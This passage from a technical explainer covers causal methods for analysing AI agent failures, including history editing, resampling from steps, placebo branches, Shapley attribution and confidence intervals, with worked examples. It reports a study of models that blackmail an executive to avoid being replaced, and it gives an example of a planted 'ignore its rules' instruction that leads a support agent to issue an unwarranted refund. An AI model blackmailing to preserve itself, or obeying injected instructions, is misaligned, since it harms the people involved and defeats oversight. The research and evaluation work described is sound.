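$$\begin{aligned} f(\text{closed}) &= 0.979 \times 0.998 + 0.497 \times 0.002 = 0.978 \\ f(\text{open}) &= 0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.744. \end{aligned}$$

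The difference is 0.234 for agent A. For agent B it is 0.0014, because the door hardly changes whether that agent collects the key. The calculation correctly shows that agent A uses the path and agent B doesn't, but 0.234 is a misleading measure of how much the path matters.

The problem is that the success rate of 0.497 without the key averages two very different situations. Without the key, the agent always fails if the door is closed and nearly always succeeds if it is open, and half the doors are open. The formula for $f(\text{open})$ applies this average to runs in which the door is open, as if half of the agents that left the key behind would be blocked. Agent A's real success rate with an open door is 0.995, well above 0.744.

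A path-specific effect avoids this by holding the door fixed for every purpose except the agent's decision about the key. For simplicity, suppose the agent always succeeds unless the door is closed and it has no key. If we hold the door closed but let the agent treat the key as it would with an open door, it succeeds 51.3% of the time. If we let it respond to the closed door, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, so the effect through the key is about 0.49. If we hold the door open, the agent succeeds with or without the key, so the effect is 0. The published 0.234 is roughly the average of these two effects and doesn't describe either kind of room.

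The same numbers show how a large effect can be invisible in the overall result. The total effect of closing the door is the change in success when everything that depends on the door is free to respond. Its direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through the key:

| What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Door open | 1 |
| Door closed, agent treats the key as if the door were open | 0.513 |
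| Door closed, agent responds to it | 0.998 |

Closing the door directly lowers the agent's success rate by about 49 percentage points but raises it by about as much through the key, so the total effect is almost zero. In the actual runs, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time with the door closed and 99.5% with it open. An analyst who saw only those two rates might have concluded that the door hardly mattered to the agent.

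With a simulator, the analyst can measure the middle row of the table directly. The analyst runs the agent with the door open and notes whether it collects the key, then rewinds to the start, closes the door and makes the agent collect or leave the key as it did before. Because both runs use the same room, this method also accounts for any effect the layout may have on both whether the agent collects the key and whether it reaches the reward, which the formula leaves out.

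### The damage and the record of it

For a language-model agent, a past event usually acts through two paths. Suppose the coding agent overwrote a settings file by mistake with its fourth command. The damaged file is still on the disk, and the conversation still shows the command. The agent might delete the other file because the damaged settings make the tests fail, or because it has read a conversation in which things were already going wrong. The analyst can edit either one:

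| | Conversation shows the mistake | Conversation shows a correct command |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file damaged | Original run | Only the history repaired |
| Settings file intact | Only the world repaired | Both repaired |

Let $Y(s, h)$ be the probability that the agent deletes the file when the world is in state $s$ and the agent has been shown history $h$. With $s$ and $h$ for the original run and $h'$ for the repaired history, the effect of the history alone is

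$$Y(s, h) - Y(s, h').$$

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect, because it holds the world in the state it actually reached. It can be zero even if the mistake caused the deletion, since the mistake may have acted entirely through the damaged file. To measure the total effect, they recommend branching before the mistake or changing the history and the world together. These methods differ slightly, because repairing both just before the twelfth command leaves commands five to eleven as they were, while after a branch before the fourth command the agent may do something else in all of them.

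Repairing only the history or only the world usually creates a state that an unedited run would not reach. The agent may open a settings file that contradicts its record of what it wrote, then run several commands to investigate. That reaction would be an effect of the edit, but it wouldn't show how the mistake influenced the original run.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) changed the world while giving the agent a fresh conversation. They collected 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with three bugs in nearly every chain, and had seven language models fix them in order. In one condition, the software reset the project before each bug and applied the official repairs for the earlier bugs. In another, the agent inherited the project as its own earlier repairs had left it. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the clean projects and 36.5% in the inherited ones,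 averaged over the models and three ways of managing long conversations.

A third condition kept the inherited project and also let the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next. The success rate was 36.9%, so on average the conversation history made almost no difference when the state of the project was held constant. It did help one model, GPT-5.5, whose success rate rose from 42.2% to 46.8%.

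The results by position help to rule out other explanations. These are the average success rates when the software summarised long conversations:

| Project and conversation | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean project, new conversation | 58.0% | 66.0% | 68.4% |
| Inherited project, new conversation | 60.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| Inherited project, same conversation | 59.3% | 36.6% | 22.0% |

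At the first bug, the agent hasn't changed anything yet, so the three conditions are identical and their results should differ only by chance. The results were within two percentage points of each other. The later bugs aren't harder in themselves, since the agents did better on them in the clean projects. With full, unsummarised conversations, the drop was smaller, and the agents still fixed 27.7% of the third bugs in the inherited projects.

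The inherited projects were often incomplete rather than damaged. In one case, the official repair changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, which caused a later test to fail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests check details that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports. An agent could therefore make a reasonable repair and still fail later because it differed from the official one. By their description, the clean project also contained the official tests for the earlier bugs, while the inherited one received only the agent's own changes. Those tests may explain some of the gap.

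Jin and colleagues also count individual failures. In 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%), the agent fixed the same bug in the clean project. They attribute these failures to the inherited state, without allowing for chance. If the agent had a 65% chance of fixing any bug, whatever the state of the project, it would succeed on retest after 65% of failures, and this method would wrongly attribute all of those failures to the inherited state. The gap between the success rates is better evidence, because chance affects both conditions equally. To attribute a particular failure, the analyst would have to run that bug many times from both states.

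### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit that an analyst can make to a history while the world stays fixed:

| Edit | What the analyst does to the coding agent's conversation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Replaces the mistaken command and its output with correct ones | Does seeing the mistake affect what the agent does now? |
| Re-attributed history | Keeps the words but presents the agent's claim as a message from a tool or user | Does it matter who appears to have said it? |
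| Length-matched history | Replaces the passage with neutral or idealised text of the same length | Does the content matter, or only the amount of text? |
| Injected error | Adds a mistake, an outdated value or a poor summary | Would this error be enough to cause the behaviour? |

If repairing the mistake stops the agent from deleting the file, the mistake was necessary in that run. If injecting the same mistake into a successful run makes the agent delete the file, the mistake was sufficient in that run. An agent with several reasons to delete the file may still delete it after the repair, even if injecting the mistake causes the deletion in the otherwise successful run.

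The clearest result on re-attribution concerns single claims in mathematics and logic, outside any simulated world. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Chen and colleagues (2026) took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them verbatim as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. This raised the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. An analyst who pastes an agent's earlier statement back into the conversation under another label may therefore change the agent's behaviour, even if the wording is identical.

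The length-matched edit is useful because deleting old messages also shortens the conversation, and the agent may work better simply because there is less text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Memory Curse*, where language models played repeated games in which each player can gain in the short term by betraying the other. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, and cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% with two visible rounds to 9.5% with eighty.

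To separate the effect of content from that of length, they always showed eighty rounds but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. With only the two most recent rounds real, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 97.4% of the time in the Trust Game (Pakhomov and Nijkamp), compared with 6.9% with a fully real history. Cooperation also recovered substantially in the other four models tested, though less when more rounds were real. Since the length was always the same, the content must have made the difference.

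The invented records were far from neutral, however. The same Llama model cooperated 50.8% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and adding 78 rounds of invented cooperation nearly doubled that rate. So the edit both removed a record of betrayals and added a long record of cooperation, which the model may have been following or simply imitating. To find out how much harm the real history did, Liu and colleagues would also need a version with 78 rounds of neutral filler. The experiment also doesn't rule out a separate effect of length, because it never varied the length while keeping the content alike.

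Another result in the paper shows why measuring a direct effect requires holding the history fixed. With eighty visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave its decision without first writing out its reasoning, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning strengthens the harmful effect of a long history. But the players' own moves make up the history, and the players that didn't reason never betrayed each other, so the two versions soon had completely different histories. The comparison therefore gives the total effect of reasoning over the whole game. To measure its direct effect, an analyst could show both versions the same history full of betrayals, taken from the reasoning version, and compare their next moves.

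### Editing the agent's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text becomes part of their later input. An analyst can edit it like any other part of the history. The stated reasons are an obvious choice for editing because they may have had no influence on what the model did.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a well-known scenario in which an AI agent that is about to be replaced discovers that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggest that they are acting to preserve themselves. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models. They restarted each chain just before every sentence and had the model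 continue 100 times from that point. They then compared outcomes between continuations that began with a different idea and those in which the original sentence was present.

A model often makes the same point a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea came back, until they had continuations without it. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. The measure of a sentence's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes,

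$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$ when the idea is absent and $q(a)$ its probability when the sentence is present. The outcomes range from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement. A divergence of zero means that removing the idea changes nothing.

Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, fewer than any other kind. Their effect, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage points in each probability. Planning sentences, such as one about emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, were harder to remove and had larger effects.

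Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like justifications after the fact than causes. This is good evidence about the role of those statements but weaker evidence about the agent's motive, because the news that the agent will be replaced stays in its inbox throughout, and the model could respond to that news without writing about survival. To test the motive, an analyst would also have to change the world, for instance by removing the emails about the replacement and keeping the ones about the affair.

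They also compared resampling with the more usual method of writing a new sentence by hand. At selected points, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. These were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from a different run of the same model. For resampling, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while the resampled ones had larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets.

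An off-support edit inserts a sentence that the model wouldn't have written at that point, and the model may ignore it or argue against it. An analyst who tries one handwritten correction and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the idea has no influence. The difference between resampled sentences and other insertions is less clear in the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67.4% of the resampled sentences and 62.0% to 64.7% of the others. The resampled sentences had no visible effect in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% for the others.

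Resampled sentences may also do more than express the intended thought. A resampled sentence can express a doubt and also state a different plan, and a filter that checks only for doubt would keep it. The larger effect might then come from the plan. An analyst could test this by matching the handwritten sentences to the resampled ones for such content. Resampling is also impractical for testing a thought that the model would almost never have.

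The same paper applies the idea of a path-specific effect to reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and picked 40 cases in which it gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times, so the hint could affect the answer only through the copied text. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. They describe the hint as a nudge that affects many small choices in the reasoning.

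The gradual rise is less informative than it seems because every copied chain had already ended in the hinted answer, and a reader given more of any argument for B is more likely to finish with B. A useful comparison would be to copy chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If these produced the same curve, the rise would reflect how reasoning leads to an answer in general and would be little evidence about hints.

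### How long two branches stay comparable

After an edit, the two branches start to diverge, and each new difference can cause others. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step the agent receives a list of the actions available on the page, and it sometimes invents one that isn't listed. To find out why, when the agent had chosen a valid action, they removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. They wanted pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent invented an action, so they could compare the agent's internal activity.

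Removing the chosen action made the agent invent one in only 38% of cases. The runs also separated at once:

| Steps after the edit | Pairs with the same choice | Similarity of the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The similarity is the share of all the words on either page that appear on both. One step after the edit, the agent made the same choice in just over a quarter of the pairs, and the pages shared about half of their words. In later steps the pages became somewhat more alike, but the agent's choices did not.

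These figures don't show how much of the difference the edit caused. Live websites change between visits, and Aghzal and colleagues report no reruns with the full list, so nobody knows how often two unaltered runs would have agreed. The edit also guaranteed a different action at the start, because it removed the one the agent had picked. An edit that left the original action available would probably separate the branches more slowly, especially in a simulator with a fixed world and shared random numbers.

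Because the branches diverge, their later steps aren't matched pairs. If the agent clicks "Search" at step three of one branch and "Back" at step three of the other, it is responding to different pages, so the difference between the clicks isn't the direct effect of the removed action. Researchers also can't find the part of the network responsible for a failure by copying its internal activity from a later step of one run into the same step of the other. That technique requires two inputs that differ in one known respect, and after a single step these differ in many.

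Two comparisons remain valid after the branches diverge. The first is between the agent's first choices after the edit. The agent makes these in situations that differ only in what the analyst changed, so comparing them gives the direct effect of the edit on that choice. The second is between final outcomes, such as whether the agent completes the task or deletes the file, which mean the same thing in both branches however far they have diverged. Over many branches, the difference in how often an outcome occurs is the total effect of the edit, including everything that followed from it. To learn which later steps contributed to that effect, the analyst has to go back and branch again at those steps.

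## Finding the step that decided the outcome

When a long run ends badly, the analyst first has to work out where to branch. This is hard to tell from the log, because the step that does the damage often just carries out an earlier decision. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund costs the company money, but the agent has already decided to do it by then. Language models are also bad at finding the decisive step from logs. Shah reports that the best of them was right only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with the decisive step marked.

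### Letting the agent choose again

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, tests each step by resampling, which means letting the unchanged agent choose again from the same moment. (Macar and colleagues did this with sentences of reasoning.) For step $k$ of a failed run, the procedure is:

1. Keep all the steps before $k$ as the log recorded them.
2. Let the agent choose again at step $k$.
3. Run forward to the end, with the agent making every later choice afresh.
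4. Repeat this $K$ times and count the failures.

Let $p_k$ be the probability of failure when the agent chooses again from step $k$ onwards. The recorded run failed, so the effect of choosing again from step $k$ is $1 - p_k$, the probability that the run would then have succeeded. Shah's software estimates this effect for every step, with a confidence interval for each estimate.

The obvious next move is to blame the step with the largest effect, but this can go wrong. Take a version of the refund run with only three steps. Suppose the agent falls for the planted instruction 30% of the time and, once it has decided on a refund, always issues it:

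| The agent chooses again from | Failure rate $p_k$ | Effect $1 - p_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, looking up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Step 2, deciding on the refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Step 3, issuing the refund | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order at step 1 did no harm, but it has the same measured effect as the decision at step 2. This is because an agent that restarts from step 1 also repeats the decision, and it decides correctly 70% of the time. In a longer run, every harmless step before the decision would have a measured effect of 0.7 for the same reason.

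Shah solves this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment, because choosing again after it no longer rescues the run. In the example, this method correctly identifies step 2.

Sharing random numbers between the branches would also solve the problem. If the agent decided at step 2 with the same random numbers as in the original run, a new choice at step 1 would leave that decision unchanged, so step 1 would have no effect. Shah leaves this as a future refinement because matching random numbers is hard once the conversations differ.

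### When the latest step is the wrong one

Taking the latest significant step makes the answer sensitive to false alarms. Suppose 20 harmless steps follow the decision, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing to rescue the run by luck, which is the usual error rate at one end of a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40.$$

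About 40% of the time, the rule would pick a step that is too late. A single false alarm after the decision changes the answer, though one before it does no harm. Longer runs have more steps at which a false alarm can occur. The analyst can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each step, which takes more continuations.

This can't happen in the refund example, because every continuation after the decision fails, so chance doesn't affect the outcome. False alarms become likely when the outcome score is noisy, for instance when a language model grades each run. Shah recommends fixed rules for scoring any result that people will rely on.

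A real but small effect can also mislead. Suppose a run's chance of failure rises from 10% to 90% at step 4, when the agent misreads a file, and from 90% to 100% at step 9, when it misses an unlikely chance to notice the mistake. The step the rule picks then depends on how many continuations the analyst can run. With few, the effect at step 9 may not be significant, and the rule picks step 4. With many, it picks step 9, although step 4 raised the chance of failure far more.

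The analyst can avoid this by subtracting neighbouring failure rates. The difference $p_{k+1} - p_k$ is how much the recorded action at step $k$ raised the chance of failure. In the refund example it is 0 for step 1, 0.7 for step 2 and 0 for step 3 (after the last step nothing is left to redraw, so $p_4 = 1$). In the other example it is 0.8 for step 4 and 0.1 for step 9, so the analyst sees both steps and how much each one mattered. Each difference combines two estimates, so it needs more continuations to be as precise as a single failure rate.

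No version of resampling finds a mistake that the agent makes almost every time. Suppose the coding agent deletes the file in 97% of continuations, wherever the analyst restarts it. Then every $p_k$ is about 0.97 and no step appears to have much effect, even though replacing the deletion with a harmless command would have saved the file. Resampling tests only whether the agent would have chosen differently, so the analyst has to supply a different action to test whether it would have helped.

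### Two mistakes that matter only together

Some failures need more than one mistake. Suppose a project is lost only if the coding agent skips the backup and later deletes a file, and that it makes each mistake independently with probability 0.3. In the recorded run it made both. The analyst can hold either mistake as recorded, hold both or hold neither, and let the agent choose the rest again:

| Mistakes held as recorded | Probability of losing the project |
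|---|---|
| Neither | $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ |
| Skipped backup | 0.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The two recorded mistakes together raised the probability from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. Resampling from the backup step redraws both steps and gives an effect of $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$. Resampling from the deletion step keeps the skipped backup and gives an effect of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. These two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total, because they count part of it twice.

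To divide the total, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several players achieve together. Imagine fixing the recorded mistakes one at a time. If the skipped backup comes first, it raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

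$$\phi_{\text{backup}} = \tfrac12(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455.$$

The deletion has the same value by symmetry, and the two add up to 0.91. An equal division is reasonable for measuring how much each mistake mattered, but the actual order is more informative for finding when the run was lost. In that order, skipping the backup raised the danger by 0.21, and deleting the file raised it by the remaining 0.7.

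The number of combinations doubles with every step, so a run of 12 steps has 4,096. Shah's software therefore samples random orders in which to fix the steps, pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops when its budget runs out.

A harder problem is that the calculation keeps some later steps fixed while resampling earlier ones. This is harmless when two mistakes are independent, but in a real run the agent might delete `old_config.py` at step 12 only because it created that file at step 5. If the software resamples step 5 and the agent doesn't create the file, the software still has to force the deletion at step 12, which no longer makes sense. This puts the run in an off-support state, one the agent would not normally reach, and the failure rate measured there is weak evidence about the original run.

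Shah tested both methods on artificial causal models in which he had planted the cause, so he knew the right answer. In a three-step model with a decisive middle step, the resampling rule found that step. In a model that fails only if two steps both go wrong, the software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. The true total was 0.91, as in the backup example. These tests show that the calculations work when the model fits their assumptions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the method on only these two synthetic models, so nobody knows how often it finds the right step in a real agent's run.

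### Supplying a better action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether other language models can find a step to change and a better action to take there. The agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop, where they read policies, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A program compares the final state of the shop's records with the correct state, so no model has to judge the result.

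A second model, the diagnoser, reads a complete failed run. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it picks one step and a replacement action for that step. The software rebuilds the state before the step by rerunning the earlier actions, and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue alone. It does this five times. The diagnoser can't pass a plan to the agent, because the software deletes or shortens the free text in the replacement action.

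A success after the replacement could still be luck. The software therefore also runs five placebo branches, which go through the same restore procedure at the same step but keep the agent's original action. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score for replacing the recorded action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

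A placebo branch at step $t$ keeps the recorded action and redraws only what comes later, whereas resampling also redraws the action. The placebo's failure rate is therefore $p_{t+1}$, the rate after the recorded action.

To find failures that the agent would not easily escape on a second try, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent also failed at least one of two fresh attempts at the same task. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step five times and discarded the run if more than one continuation succeeded. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. The agents recovered by themselves at the first irreversible step only 3.5% of the time.

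Of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate most, by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it least, by 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model diagnoses best. The scores also depended on the settings. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Haiku scored 47.4 points when Canale and Soulis ran it at the maximum.

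They also picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action there. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. A diagnoser that named a random step and recommended the agent's original action would therefore get credit for repairing more than a quarter of the failures if there were no placebo. With the placebo, this strategy scored −0.6, which differs from zero only by chance.

In Canale and Soulis's results, the placebo removed only about 2 to 12 points from a model's raw success rate, much less than the 27.7% they say it removes from every score. The diagnosers placed about 60% of their repairs in the last quarter of the run, where the agent seldom recovered without help. The correction depends on the step, so each repair needs a placebo at its own step rather than an average.

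### One failure and thirteen diagnoses

The failure on which the diagnosers disagreed most came from a task about compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued a series of refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checking program found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. These are the 13 diagnoses and what happened when the software tried them:

| Diagnosers | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Score |
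|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | Step 43: a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Two models | Step 43: a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Two models | Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| One model | Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| One model | Step 42: a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last diagnosis shows why the score needs a placebo even when the repair fails. Counting successes alone would give this diagnosis a zero, the same as a harmless but useless suggestion. But the repair did harm, because it replaced a correct refund with a larger, incorrect one. When the placebo kept the correct refund and let the agent write its email again, the agent succeeded in three of five continuations.

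The placebos also help to locate the mistake. The agent failed in two of five continuations after the recorded refund at step 42, and in four of five after the recorded email at step 43, so the email seems to have raised the chance of failure from about 40% to about 80%. Steps 35 to 42 may have helped the agent. When the analyst restarted it after step 34, it failed all five times, probably because it had to work out the remaining refunds again and got some of them wrong. These figures are rough because each rests on five continuations, so one different result would change a figure by 20 percentage points.

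The score can show that some action at a step can rescue the run, but it can't rule one out, because it depends on the proposed action as well as the step. At step 34, one order lookup led to three successes and another to only one, so the step would have looked much less important if nobody had tried the better lookup. Every diagnoser failed on five of the 62 failed runs. Some of these runs may have contained several independent mistakes, which no single action could correct. In the 13 runs with three or more kinds of fault, the average score was only 13.4 points.

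### Repairs and lucky reruns

A method that counts any success as proof will find many causes that aren't there. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three corrections for each step of a failed run. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \max_{k = 1, 2, 3} \mathbb{1}[\text{success with correction } k].$$

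The method doesn't compare its corrections with a placebo, so a lucky recovery can make a harmless step look decisive. Suppose the corrections do nothing and the agent recovers by luck 27.7% of the time, as it did at random steps in OpsWorld. With three continuations per step, the chance that a harmless step scores 1 is $1 - 0.723^3$, or about 62%. A lower rate of lucky recovery doesn't solve the problem when a run has many steps. If only 3.5% of continuations recover by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 harmless steps scores 1 is $1 - 0.965^{60}$, or about 88%.

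Bonagiri and colleagues' own experiments depended less on this kind of luck, but they had other weaknesses. On a set of programming tasks, the software could run the corrected program, which gives a definite answer. On two sets of web-search tasks, a language model predicted whether the altered run would have succeeded, instead of the software continuing it. A manual check of 30 repairs from each set confirmed 91% of them on one and 86% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer to the task and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, scores fell by 21 percentage points on one set of web tasks and 6 on the other. Some corrections may therefore have worked by bringing the answer into the run, which a correction could do at almost any step.

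Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured how much such shortcuts reduce the benefit of the chosen repair. They tried many single-step repairs on failed runs in a small grid world and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and estimated how much each one raised the agent's chance of success over its original action. They then chose repairs by three published rules, one of which, based on *CausalFlow*, accepts a repair if a single replay succeeds. These repairs raised the chance of success by 23 to 58 percentage points less than repairs chosen by comparing estimated gains. The rules identify repairs that worked at least once but don't rank them.

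Rerunning the whole task makes it even harder to tell a repair from luck, because the new run may never reach the situation in which the old one failed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three systems of cooperating language-model agents on web tasks. They compared full reruns with a single intervention in the middle of the recorded run:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
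|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. Without the plain rerun for comparison, an evaluation might have presented the 4.29% for reflection as a modest success. Chance can also make a successful run fail when it is repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

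The intervention at a suspicious step did much better than any rerun. At that step the system received an instruction based on what seemed to have gone wrong, but at random or last steps it received no such evidence. The gain could therefore come from the choice of step, the instruction or both, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the same instruction at a random step could separate these effects. A placebo branch that restarts at the suspicious step without an instruction would show how often the system recovers there by itself.

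A rerun can reach the correct final answer without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages the agent retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In a full rerun, the agent still lacked the records but gave the accepted answer of 30%, and said it was relying on general historical patterns. The evaluation counted this as a repair.

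### Where to repair a run and where it went wrong

A placebo can show that a replacement action rescued the run, but the failure may have begun at a different step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The analyst can rescue this run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40, and either repair gets full credit if it works. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim of failure attribution as finding the earliest step responsible for the failure, which here would be step 5. Under Shah's rule, the deciding step would be later if the agent still had a fair chance of choosing the right refund without having read the policy.

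Both kinds of repair worked in OpsWorld. Actions that made the agent read something it had skipped scored 41.1 points on average, and actions that redid the faulty operation scored 46.5. Diagnosers scored 48.1 points when they chose the same step as most of the others and 30.5 when they chose a different one. These averages cover different failures, so they don't show which kind of repair is better. But diagnosers often found a working repair at a step other than the one most of them chose.

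The best place for a repair also depends on which agent continues the run. In one failed ALFWorld run by the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, Liao and Liang found that the most useful repair was to go to the fridge at the first step. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B took over the same run, that repair didn't help because the larger model already succeeded from there without it. Its best repair was to go to the fridge at step 20. A third model, Qwen3.8-flash, succeeded from every point they tried, so no repair helped it. All three models continued the same recorded failure, so the step where it began stayed the same even though the best repair changed.

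This was common across the failures studied in ALFWorld. The larger model's continuations pointed to the same step as the small agent's own in only 32% of runs. Chance explains part of the disagreement, since two halves of the small agent's own continuations agreed in only 62% of runs. An analyst who wants a repair that works for a particular agent should therefore have that agent produce the continuations, even if a stronger model is available.

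To find where a failure began, the analyst can treat the mistake itself as the outcome. In the refund example, the analyst branches at earlier steps and records whether the agent issues the right refund at step 40 on its own. If it does so far more often after reading the policy at step 5 than in placebo branches from that step, skipping the policy contributed to the wrong refund. A repair at step 40 can't show this, because it supplies the right refund whether or not the agent has read the policy.

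## How many runs are needed, and which explanations they separate

Suppose the support agent issues the right refund in four of five branches where it has read the policy, but in only one of five placebo branches. This suggests that reading the policy helps, but with five runs on each side, the true rates could be far from 80% and 20%, so the analyst has to work out how strong the evidence is.

### From counts to probabilities

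*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* turns counts into probabilities with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely before the first run. If the agent then succeeds in $s$ of $n$ runs, the updated distribution of its success rate $p$, and the mean of that distribution, are

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(s+1,\ n-s+1), \qquad \hat p = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

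This method adds one imaginary run per outcome, so an agent that never fails in $n$ runs gets $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the highest estimate $n$ runs can produce. If the recurring 0.996 is this ceiling, solving for $n$ gives 248, though any $n$ from 221 to 283 rounds to the same figure. The 0.998 in the key-and-door experiment is also consistent with a ceiling, because the door's two positions divide the 1,000 runs into halves, and 500 runs without a failure give 501/502.

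An estimate also needs an interval. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they report only the number of samples, which could lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of a failure. The middle 95% of the Beta distribution provides an interval. For 250 successes in 250 runs, it is 98.5% to 99.99%. In the refund example, it is 36% to 96% with the policy and 4% to 64% without it, so reading the policy could be decisive or make very little difference.

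Many evaluations use a different formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the plain success rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that this interval has zero width when the agent always succeeds or always fails, so five successes in five runs would give a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Beta interval with the flat prior or the Wilson interval, a frequentist formula that also works well with few runs.

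### What no failures in n runs allows

A clean record of $n$ independent runs limits an agent's failure rate in the same way that 24 matching restores limited the error rate of a replay procedure. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, as a way to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had suffered.

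| Runs without a failure | Estimated failure rate, flat prior | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
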